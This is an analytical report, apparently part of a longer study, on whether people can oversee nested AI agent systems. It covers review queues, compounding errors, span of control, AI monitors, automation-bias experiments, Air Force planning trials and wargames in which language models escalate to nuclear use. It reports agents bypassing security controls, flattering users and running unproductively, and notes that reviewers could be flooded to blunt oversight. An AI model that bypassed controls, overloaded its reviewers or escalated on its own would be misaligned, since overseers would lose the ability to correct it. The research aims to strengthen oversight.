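People may be too slow, too few or too poorly informed to correct a nested AI system, and arithmetic can give a rough estimate of each limit. Most of the figures in the examples are invented, so the examples show what would make human review fail, but not whether any army or company is close to that point.

### The time available

A person intervenes in time only if

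time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose an agent will send a confidential file to an outside firm in four minutes. A supervisor who needs a minute to notice, two minutes to understand, 30 seconds to decide and 15 seconds to act stops the transfer with 15 seconds to spare. If the request came through one more agent, whose log takes another 30 seconds to read, the supervisor is 15 seconds too late to stop it.

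Understanding is usually the hardest part of human review to speed up. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) models a person and a machine as two decision cycles that may run at very different speeds. In its example, software at an imaginary airport recommends a new landing order when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. The recommendation is useless if the controller can't understand it quickly enough. After a few such episodes, the controller may ignore the software or accept its advice without understanding it, so early time pressure can make later review worse.

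According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), more autonomy can shorten the time people have to intervene and give each person more systems to watch. Available time is one of the best predictors of whether a remote supervisor takes over successfully, and often a better one than experience.

A ten-minute hold on outgoing files would give the supervisor plenty of time to intervene. The hold has to come before the action because emergency stops and rollbacks may not work against irreversible actions, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out. The delay also makes agents less useful, since people use them largely to avoid waiting.

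### How fast the agents multiply

Suppose an orchestrator calls five agents, each of those calls five more, and each of those calls another five. One request then starts 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 agents. If each agent makes one decision a minute and a person needs two minutes to review a decision, every minute of operation creates 310 minutes of review. Reviewing every decision would therefore take 310 people working without a break, while reviewing a random one percent would take four.

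| Layers below the orchestrator | Agents called | Reviewers to check everything | Reviewers to check 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 1 |
| 3 | 155 | 310 | 4 |
| 4 | 780 | 1,560 | 16 |

A tool that halved the time per review would halve the number of reviewers needed, but adding one layer multiplies that number by about five. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model of the human effort needed to direct AI agents. In that model, better agents reduce the effort per task, but a task twice as large still takes about twice the effort. The paper presents this as a useful simplification rather than a proven law.

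The figure of 310 assumes that agents keep working while people review what they have done. If each agent stopped after every decision and waited for approval, it would complete one decision every three minutes, and 104 reviewers could keep up. With only ten reviewers, the system would slow to five decisions a minute. People would still control it, though the delay would probably frustrate its owner. A high volume of decisions makes review fail only where actions go ahead without approval, or where something outside the system, such as an incoming missile, requires a response before the review is finished.

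### When the queue backs up

Even a reviewer with spare capacity can answer too late, because requests arrive unevenly. In the standard model of a queue with one server, set out in MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue*, the average time from arrival to completion, waiting included, is

1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

If a reviewer can clear 30 cases an hour and 20 arrive each hour, a case takes six minutes on average, including the wait. At 27 arrivals an hour it takes 20 minutes, and at 29 it takes an hour, of which 58 minutes is waiting. Above 30, the queue grows without limit. At 33, an eight-hour shift would end with about 24 cases still waiting.

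Bestavros (2003), in *Elementary Queuing Analysis*, lists the assumptions behind the formula:

- Cases arrive at random and independently, from a source so large that one arrival does not affect the next.
- Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones.
- One reviewer takes cases in order of arrival.
- The queue can grow to any length without losing cases.
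- Cases arrive more slowly than the reviewer can clear them, and the queue has settled into a steady state.

Nested systems are likely to break the first assumption. An orchestrator that launches 20 agents together may receive 20 requests for permission at once. If those were the whole hour's work, the reviewer would still finish within the hour, but the average answer would take 21 minutes instead of six, and the last would take 40. Changing the second assumption so that every review takes exactly two minutes would halve the average wait, but the limit would still be 30 reviews an hour.

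Averages also don't show how many answers miss a deadline. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling agents as they run, ties human review to the "reversibility window", the period in which someone can still undo an action. If this window were ten minutes, about 19 percent of answers in the standard model would come too late at 20 arrivals an hour, 61 percent at 27 and 85 percent at 29. At the two higher rates, most answers would be late even though the reviewer could, on average, handle cases faster than they arrived.

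Conscientious reviewing can itself overload the queue, because cases sent back for correction have to be reviewed again. If a reviewer receives 27 new cases an hour and sends back a tenth of all the cases they review, including repeats, the total comes to 30 an hour, which is exactly the limit. In practice, people in this position would probably start skimming, as in the improvisation that Hill and Gerras describe, which would make the queue look healthy but the review worthless.

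### Small errors in long chains

If each of 155 steps is right 99 percent of the time and the steps fail independently, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁵⁵, or about 21 percent. At 99.9 percent each, it would be 86 percent. Many errors do no damage, so the chance of a disaster is lower than the chance of at least one error. If an agent misreads one of the fifty web pages behind a report, for example, the report may be unaffected. A strike chain has less redundancy, since every later stage relies on the label that the classifier gives the target.

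Errors in nested systems are also unlikely to be independent. Agents often run on the same underlying model, so an input that confuses one may confuse the rest. In the extreme case, all 155 steps are right in 99 percent of runs and all are wrong in the other 1 percent. The average is still 1.55 errors per run, the same as with independent errors, but bad runs are rarer and far worse. Tomašev and colleagues warn that too little diversity among the agents that receive tasks could produce such correlated failures and set off cascades. Human reviewers also can't rely as much on agreement among agents, because it is weak evidence that they are right when they share the same blind spot.

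If an independent check after each step caught 90 percent of mistakes, the chance that at least one got through would fall from 79 percent to 14 percent. If the checker shared the agents' blind spots and caught only 40 percent, the chance would still be 61 percent. A checker that wrongly rejected two percent of good decisions would also raise about three false alarms a minute across the 155 agents, enough to keep more than six people busy.

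Some errors grow as they pass from one system to the next. Larwood and colleagues describe a system that shows a green light above 50 percent and a red one otherwise, so a tiny change in its input can reverse its output. Several such systems in a row may amplify the instability. Engineers can dampen it by requiring a larger change before the light switches back. A classifier that wavers between "launcher" and "fuel tanker" could likewise make a planner alternate between two quite different strikes, unless engineers had built in a similar rule.

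### How many agents one person can supervise

Managers have long asked how many people one supervisor can reliably oversee, a number called the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues apply the term to AI and consider it crucial to find out how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. They give no number, and say that it depends on the goal, the field and how much reliability is worth. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that even a single agent already acts too fast and too often for the person legally responsible for it to oversee.

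Robotics offers a formula. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define "fan-out" as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) ÷ interaction effort

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator ignores it. Interaction effort is roughly how long the operator must attend to it before leaving it alone again. A robot that runs for 18 minutes after two minutes of attention has a fan-out of ten, which is an estimate of how many such robots one operator can run at once.

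Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* gives a simpler version, which estimates how many robots one operator can control by dividing the time a robot is active after a command by the time the operator spends on it. This explains why one person can't drive two cars at once but can manage many factory robots that each take a day to set up and then run for months.

Both formulas overstate how many robots one person can handle if the effort per robot is treated as fixed, because that effort rises with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide the operator's work into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and remembering takes longer when their situations are more varied. If these delays doubled the effort in the example to four minutes, the fan-out would drop from ten to 5.5. Their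 early estimates of neglect time were also too high, because users stepped in before a robot got stuck, either because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot.

The formula doesn't transfer well to AI agents. The simplest simulated robots stopped when they hit a tree, which made it obvious that they needed help. An agent that has misunderstood its task may keep working, so its neglect time, measured by output, would look excellent. A manager who relied on that figure would give each supervisor too many agents. The number of agents a supervisor can safely oversee may also fall between the first hour and the sixth because of the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

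### Enough responses to match the faults

A supervisor with enough time may still lack requisite variety, the range of responses that Chin and colleagues consider necessary for control. Ashby (1956), a psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, stated the need for it as a law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. The proof imagines a game. One player picks a disturbance, the other sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. Assume that under any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then

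number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

If there are nine disturbances and the second player has only three responses, that player cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below three, so it cannot always get the one it wants. The law follows from how outcomes can be arranged in a table, so new inventions cannot change it.

Ashby adds that a controller's ability to regulate is limited by the channel through which it receives information. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, and describing each division's manoeuvres takes a million bits a day. Countering every move would therefore require ten million bits a day. Ten signallers, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours at two bits per letter, can deliver 576,000 bits, less than six percent of that total. Even with perfect intelligence, the general could dictate orders amounting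 to less than four percent of it.

*The CASE Framework* (2026) applies the law to companies that use AI agents. It argues that the variety of what agents can do grows with their number, tools and freedom, while the variety of human thought does not, so unaided oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". This conclusion is too strong, because the proof assumes that one response never turns two disturbances into the same outcome, and an off switch turns different faults into the same outcome, a stopped system. If stopping is safe, a person with a single button can deal with any number of different faults, as long as they can tell that something is wrong. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* makes the same objection using the example of a bacterium, which copes with a complicated environment with only two behaviours, moving randomly at a faster or slower rate.

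The law applies more strongly where stopping a system is itself harmful. Shutting down air defences during an attack replaces one danger with another, so a commander needs responses that match the particular fault. The remedies in *The CASE Framework* are sensible for such cases. An organisation can increase what people can handle, for example with summaries and alerts, reduce what agents can do, or let each team supervise its own agents within limits set by the centre. Armies already delegate in this way, so a general does not need to counter every enemy manoeuvre in person.

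### Failures that interact

In all of these models, a reviewer could in principle recognise a fault. The sociologist Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which Hill and Gerras borrow, concerns combinations of faults that nobody can recognise in time. He developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow (2012) explains in *Getting to Catastrophe* that in a normal accident, everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact in a way that nobody expected and bring down the system.

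A normal accident requires both complexity and tight coupling. A system is complex, in Perrow's sense, when no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary from a US health agency. An encyclopedia entry, *Normal Accidents*, gives the example of two faults that start a fire and silence the alarm. People could still put the fire out if they had enough time, so complexity alone does not cause a normal accident. Perrow's theory therefore leads back to the inequality about time, but adds that understanding the problem may take longer than anyone has planned for.

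Nested AI systems can have both properties. In the hypothetical strike on a fuel tanker, a reviewer who checked each stage against its own specification would have approved both omissions that together made the strike so dangerous.

Perrow's remedy is modularity, which means dividing a system so that a failure in one part does not spread to the rest. For agents, that could mean separate permissions and a pause between stages. Modularity would also let engineers test each part alone, but those tests would miss faults that arise only when the parts interact.

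Perrow's theory is easy to overuse. He did not count Chernobyl or Fukushima as normal accidents, because managers had failed to take safety seriously. He said much the same of the 2008 financial crash, in which tight coupling spread the damage but firms had ignored years of warnings. An organisation that gave one person 155 agents to supervise and then called the resulting failure inevitable would be misusing the theory. The theory also provides no measure of complexity or coupling, so it can't be used to work out how many layers are too many.

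### Sampling and sorting

Four people can check one percent of what 155 agents decide. That sample is enough to estimate how often the system goes wrong, but checking it is a poor way to stop any particular mistake. If one decision in a hundred is bad, the agents make about 93 bad decisions an hour, and the reviewers will take about 65 minutes on average to reach the first one. That may be acceptable for a fault that a company can correct afterwards, such as a badly worded reply to a customer, but not for air strikes.

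*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed cap on how much an institution reviews, so that reviewers can do the job properly. If demand keeps growing at a steady rate while capacity stays fixed, the share of decisions that people sample for review must fall towards zero. The four reviewers could review at most 1.3 percent of the decisions made by 155 agents, and about a quarter of one percent if a fourth layer brought the total to 780.

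It is better to focus reviewers' limited attention on the steps that matter most. Tomašev and colleagues would let software reassign a failed task if its effects are reversible, but would have it stop the work or call a person if the task is critical and irreversible. Reid and colleagues recommend sending people only high-impact or irreversible actions, setting a maximum load for each reviewer, and slowing or pausing the agents when cases exceed that load. They would also plant errors to check that reviewers are still paying attention. Slowing the agents is probably the most valuable of these measures, because it is the only one that guarantees a stable queue.

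If two percent of the 155 agents' decisions were irreversible, seven people could review them all, but software would first have to identify them. If it missed one in twenty, about nine irreversible actions an hour would go ahead without review. A step's importance may also become clear only later. Leaving the runner-up label off the commander's page, for example, would have looked like a formatting choice at the time.

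Sending more cases to human reviewers as a precaution can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires as the load rises, and finds that safety first improves and then declines as the software refers more actions. Suppose ten dangerous actions occur in an hour. If a fresh reviewer sees only the ten most suspicious cases, eight of them dangerous, and recognises 90 percent of those eight, the reviewer will stop about seven. If a tired reviewer sees 60 cases, including all ten dangerous ones, and recognises half of those ten, the reviewer will stop five. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests. Turan presents these as results of a model that should be tested in experiments on people.

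### Shorter chains and narrower permissions

Limiting the depth of delegation has a large effect because most agents are in the bottom layer. Going from three layers to two cuts the number of agents from 155 to 30 and the number of people needed for full review from 310 to 60, and it raises the chance that every step is right from 21 to 74 percent. But a limit on depth alone is easy to evade, because an orchestrator that calls 155 agents directly has only one layer below it and creates just as much to review. Organisations that want to control the volume of work to review need to limit the total number of agents, or how fast they act.

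Depth causes a different problem because it puts agents further from the original request. Tomašev and colleagues note that when A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A often can't monitor C directly, perhaps because B does not want to reveal its supplier. They propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report. A must then judge how well B monitors C, and needs some reason to trust B, such as outside certification. Each extra layer adds another such judgement. A limit on depth is therefore useful even if it does not reduce the number of agents, but it is hard to enforce when B belongs to another company.

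The tight permissions that Stix and colleagues recommend can also apply along a chain of agents. Tomašev and colleagues want each agent to pass on only the access that a subtask needs. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) extend this idea by requiring permissions to narrow at each step and allowing them to carry conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds". They argue that the access tokens many websites use work poorly in such chains because their contents are fixed once issued. When a permission expires, the agent has to stop even if nobody intervenes. But narrowing permissions doesn't help much when the task itself requires the dangerous one, as it would if the last agent in a strike chain had permission only to transmit a firing order.

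### AI reviewers

AI systems could check all 155 decisions a minute and pass only the doubtful ones to people. If they passed on two percent, seven people could review them. This is the most powerful response to the problem of volume, but its reliability is the hardest to establish. The calculation for checks also applies to AI reviewers, which cut the risk sharply if their judgement is independent but leave most of it in place if they share the agents' blind spots. *Law at the Speed of AI* stresses that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that noticing a problem does not prevent it. A person or system with the authority to stop the action still has to do so.

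Researchers have proposed several ways to keep human judgement involved. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes debates in which two AI systems argue for and against a claim while a person judges, and hierarchies of AI evaluators that supervise one another, with human judgement at the top. Other researchers train a model to assess each intermediate step rather than only the final answer. This works best in mathematics, where a program can check each step. According to the paper, it is too early to rank these methods for agents in everyday use. In general, weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones to some extent, but less reliably as the gap in ability widens.

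How much AI reviewers help probably depends more on the task than on how many there are. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research finding that oversight scales worst where work is easy to do and hard to verify. An AI reviewer can run a program's tests in seconds, but it cannot determine whether a vehicle is a fuel tanker if no sensor recorded the necessary evidence. Adding more reviewers with the same images would not help.

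### Sharp limits and gradual ones

Few of these limits would seem abrupt to the people approaching them. Queue capacity is the sharpest in theory, because waits are finite just below it and grow without bound just above it. Yet a reviewer who can clear 30 cases an hour and receives 31 falls behind by only one case an hour, so a whole shift might pass before anyone noticed. The time limit is sharp for a single action, which a person either stops or does not, but across thousands of actions of varying difficulty, the share of interventions that come too late rises slowly. Errors also accumulate gradually. If each step is 99 percent reliable, the chance of a flawless run halves with roughly every 69 additional steps, without a sharp drop at any particular step.

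The rule an organisation sets for unanswered requests can turn a gradual decline in human review into a sudden one. If requests are refused by default, an overloaded reviewer brings the agents to a halt, and everyone finds out quickly. Under a rule of default approval, the same backlog lets the agents continue unsupervised, and people may not notice the problem until it has caused harm.

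## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

The models above require measured values, especially for how many systems one person can follow and how often that person catches a mistake. Researchers have tested both in experiments, mostly with short tasks in which an error harms nobody. In some experiments, one person directed a hundred robots. In another, people checking only a short piece of code missed most of the hidden errors.

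### One commander and a hundred robots

Military drones usually need at least one operator each, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations. OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aimed for far fewer operators per machine, with teams of up to 250 ground and air robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, used its field exercises to study one "swarm commander" in charge of 100 machines. The commander completed the missions, often in difficult conditions. An algorithm that estimated workload from five components showed that the commander often exceeded the overload threshold, though "just for a few minutes at a time", according to Julie Adams in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*.

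The paper's answer to the question in its title is "Yes!", which is fair if the question is about completing missions. But a commander can complete a mission without noticing that one robot has misread its orders. How much a few minutes of overload matters also depends on what the robots can do in that time.

Who counts as the "one person" also matters. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a different team in the same programme, which divided the human work into five roles. The commander followed the mission on a screen but did not directly command the swarm. An operator turned the plan into tactics, a "health engineer" watched the network and the individual robots, and others worked in the field.

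The best argument for keeping a supervisor comes from an underground exploration contest that allowed each team only one human supervisor. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that designed its robots to need very little human help. At the team's first competition, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported objects in the wrong place or as the wrong type, and the team later gave the supervisor more ways to step in. The supervisor's workload grew with the number of robots, until some seemingly small changes to the interface reduced it drastically.

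### Wrong advice about an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation was wrong about half the time.

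The researchers expected people who knew a little about AI to trust it most, and the results fit. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25 percent as background increased, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. People also switched more when the image was harder, and less if they had done well in practice rounds. The curve is plausible, but only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so there is little data at its upper end. Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, because it was sometimes correct.

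Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier images, where participants could see the right answer for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the comparison group, in 3.9 percent of trials compared with 9.0 percent. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the paper's statistical model gives about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group.

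The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and concludes that distrust was much more common than excessive trust. The 45 percent is probably too high. It was calculated from nearly as many trials as there were easy trials with AI advice, which suggests that it includes trials where the AI agreed with the participant. If so, participants who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice.

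Participants in both studies gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, an advantage that the commander in the strike example lacks. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer first, an effect called anchoring. The aircraft test also covered only errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice. It did not measure how often people fail to act because a system gave no warning, which is the danger when software leaves "fuel tanker" off the page.

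### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants each supervise an AI coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, with a comment that explained the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect: it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The experimenters had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

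Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects for which the study has results, about the same rate as the weaker checker in the earlier arithmetic. Still, without the participants, all 71 would have gone uncorrected.

In 79 percent of the cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Some had run only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect. Others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

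How thoroughly participants said they had checked was a better clue to whether they had caught a defect than how confident they said they were. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and ten of them said they had been more thorough on the one they caught. An organisation that asks reviewers to certify their confidence in a result would therefore learn more by asking how thoroughly they checked it.

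### Getting back into the loop

Someone who has only been watching a system may not understand the situation well enough to take over when it fails. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, an early kind of AI adviser, and then made the adviser fail. Poor awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much control people had kept made a large difference to their awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from working through a problem to passively receiving answers.

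Navigating with a 1990s expert system differs greatly from supervising a chain of agents. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues did not measure recovery time directly. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Those times include writing prompts and waiting for the agent, so the five-minute difference is only a rough guide to how long careful checking takes. Even so, five minutes is longer than the four that the supervisor in the earlier example had to stop a confidential file from leaving.

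In the same study, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this is typical, one success is enough to undo the extra alertness that follows a failure. But the second figure comes from only six people, and participants caught nearly the same share of silent defects before their first visible failure (about 39 percent) as after it (about 40 percent). The result needs to be repeated with more people before anyone designs a system around it.

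### What training, interfaces and workload change

Skill in the underlying work seems to help people catch defects more than practice with agents does. In the coding study, beginners caught 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is a problem for organisations that expect agents to do the work through which people now acquire such skill. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment complained of coding skills "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI".

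Feedback may help too. After the first round, the experimenters showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they caught then rose from 28 to 51 percent, while their confidence hardly changed. Everyone received this feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

The cadets did better than the public and also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They switched answers 8.5 percent of the time when the experimenters described it as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but Kahn and her co-authors acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took part in 2025, three years after the public survey, when AI was more familiar.

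In the coding study, a visible failure helped people most reliably. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues finds that interface designs reduce automation bias most when they make users check the answer for themselves, and that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. So the commander might be less likely to question a draft order that is clearer and better written.

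Workload is hard to monitor. In the coding study, participants who caught a silent defect spent 62 percent of the task not typing, probably because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it. An employer that used keystrokes to measure diligence would reward the people who missed the defect. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish catches from misses, and eye movements did not do so reliably.

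### How far the laboratory resembles work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of AI oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. This biases the results in more than one direction. The coding agent was wrong in four of six tasks and the aircraft adviser in about half its recommendations, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than someone supervising a deployed system that fails once in a thousand uses. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

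Low stakes probably have the opposite effect. Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said they checked important work more carefully than trivial work, and an officer responsible for lives would presumably try harder than a volunteer. But trying harder does not help much if the officer is exhausted or has twenty seconds per target.

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues looked at ordinary use instead. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way its user had not expected. The most common complaint was that agents kept running without making progress. The researchers sorted the failures into 23 types and asked 73 experienced users to rate written examples. These users thought the more serious types were harder to notice.

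This was a survey of opinions, with 14 to 17 people rating each type of failure, so it cannot show how often anyone would catch a real one. As in any survey of users, participants could report only the failures they had noticed. Thirteen of 16 had experienced excessive flattery or apology from an agent, but only five of 17 had known one to bypass a security control, which may be because such bypasses are rare or because they are well hidden. Supervisors' reports are therefore a poor measure of how often agents fail, especially since only about half of the participants could describe a specific failure before they saw the examples.

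The findings may also become outdated quickly. Between January 2025 and June 2026, failures to follow instructions or agreed plans fell from 31 to 21 percent of reported problems, while runaway, wasteful or unfinished work grew as a share. Supervisors trained to catch earlier errors may miss the kinds that have become more common.

### Battle plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has compared human planners with AI tools in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the first, in 2025, crews worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with AI prototypes, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force reported that planning was seven times faster with the AI, with no more mistakes than before. Some of that gain could have come from practice, since the crews used the AI second.

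In the U.S. Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, human staff produced three attack plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to a general cited in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the software's accuracy was on par with humans' and that a single algorithm adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent.

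Much of the gain in speed disappears if someone has to check the output. A planner who needed two minutes to check each of the ten plans would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three by hand. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking one tool's solutions for ten seconds each would take a person nearly 17 hours.

In the third experiment, the AI tools planned in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable, according to Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) substantially qualifies this comparison. The organisers chose unfamiliar problems and deliberately put the staff under stress,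 and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The company behind the best tool had prepared the briefing data so that its software could read it. This kind of planning is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

Even with those qualifications, the result weakens the assumption that a human check always adds safety. Suppose reviewers caught 60 percent of the errors of a tool that was right 70 percent of the time, but only 10 percent of the errors of a tool that was right 97 percent of the time, because they had mostly stopped checking. Of every 100 plans, 12 bad ones would get past them with the first tool and about three with the second. The second tool would still be much safer, but its reviewers would contribute almost nothing. These catch rates are invented, because the Air Force's published results score the plans and do not give the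 share of bad AI plans that operators caught. That share would be a much better measure of human control than the software's speed.

### Three tools in a row

A follow-up in May 2026, called MASH, came closer to a nested system. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that each simulation linked three tools from different companies, whereas earlier rounds had tested tools for one function at a time. One tool identified and categorised possible objects of interest, another matched them with available forces, and the last generated courses of action, much like the strike chain in the earlier example. Software that the Air Force calls an "orchestrator" passed data between the tools, but it was not described as an AI agent.

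One air battle manager said a team that had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking could now do five or six in that time. The Air Force was still analysing the data when it announced the experiment. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an official account of the latest DASH round, Henley says that good human-machine teams free up operators' mental capacity, but gives no figures for speed or errors.

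None of these experiments varied the number of layers between the person and the action while keeping the task the same. Comparing MASH with DASH 2 cannot isolate the effect of layers because their tools and tasks differed. Mittal and colleagues found complaints that agents created unnecessary sub-agents or gave sub-agents too much access, but these made up only 42 of 6,623 reported failures, and the Reddit counts did not correspond to how often their survey participants had experienced each type of failure. The claim that nesting makes errors harder for people to catch therefore still depends on reasoning and calculation.

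A direct test would not be difficult to design. Experimenters could plant the same error, such as a wrong label on a vehicle, in a system with one tool and in a chain of three, give comparable crews the same amount of time with each, and count how many crews caught it. They could then repeat the test with the system's second-choice label visible, to find out whether any difference came from the extra layers or from the missing information. The Air Force already has the tools, the software that links them and crews who know how to run the scenarios.

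## Wargames and crisis simulations with AI systems

Researchers simulate wars to study whether leaders would manage to stop their machines, since nobody can start a real war to find out. In a wargame, players take the roles of governments or commanders and make moves under rules, and an umpire or a formula determines the effects of each move. Language models can now fill any of these roles, including the umpire's. A tabletop exercise is less structured, with people in assigned roles talking through a crisis as the organisers reveal it in stages. Both formats can reveal a sequence of events that nobody had thought of, but they can't show how likely a war is, because designers choose situations that are already dangerous.

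### Two earlier games

For its exploratory report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the US research institute RAND ran a wargame in which people commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. To show resolve, players changed how much autonomy their systems had. The systems' speed also led to unintended escalation. RAND concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals on which deterrence depends, especially signals of de-escalation. One game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen.

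*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) measured the behaviour of language models as military planners, which earlier research had mostly just described. In each run, one model played all eight fictional nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. It chose each nation's moves from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. A second model summarised the consequences, so the first model received information about them only through another AI system. The team ran ten games for each of five models in each of three starting scenarios, 150 in all, and no human could intervene in any of them.

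The researchers sorted actions into six levels of severity and scored each action with the formula

score = 2ˣ − 4

where x runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for nuclear use. A conciliatory act scores −2 and a nuclear one scores 60, so it takes 30 conciliatory acts to cancel one nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. For GPT-3.5, nuclear actions made up only 0.21 percent of the total in the scenario that began peacefully, but the nations acted so often that this came to an average of 1.2 per game.

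GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, averaged about 20 nuclear actions per game, and one reason in its output was "We have it! Let's use it." All of these models are now obsolete, but the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base suggests that safety training can greatly change how readily a model escalates.

### Nuclear crises between newer models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns, and no person could approve or veto the models' decisions. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

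In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller nuclear weapons on the battlefield. The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level moves.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 games, or 95 percent of the total, while King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats. Payne's count appears to include every game that reached the tactical level or higher, and some of the higher options, such as a "strategic nuclear threat", are threats rather than strikes. Actual nuclear use may therefore have occurred in fewer than 95 percent of games.

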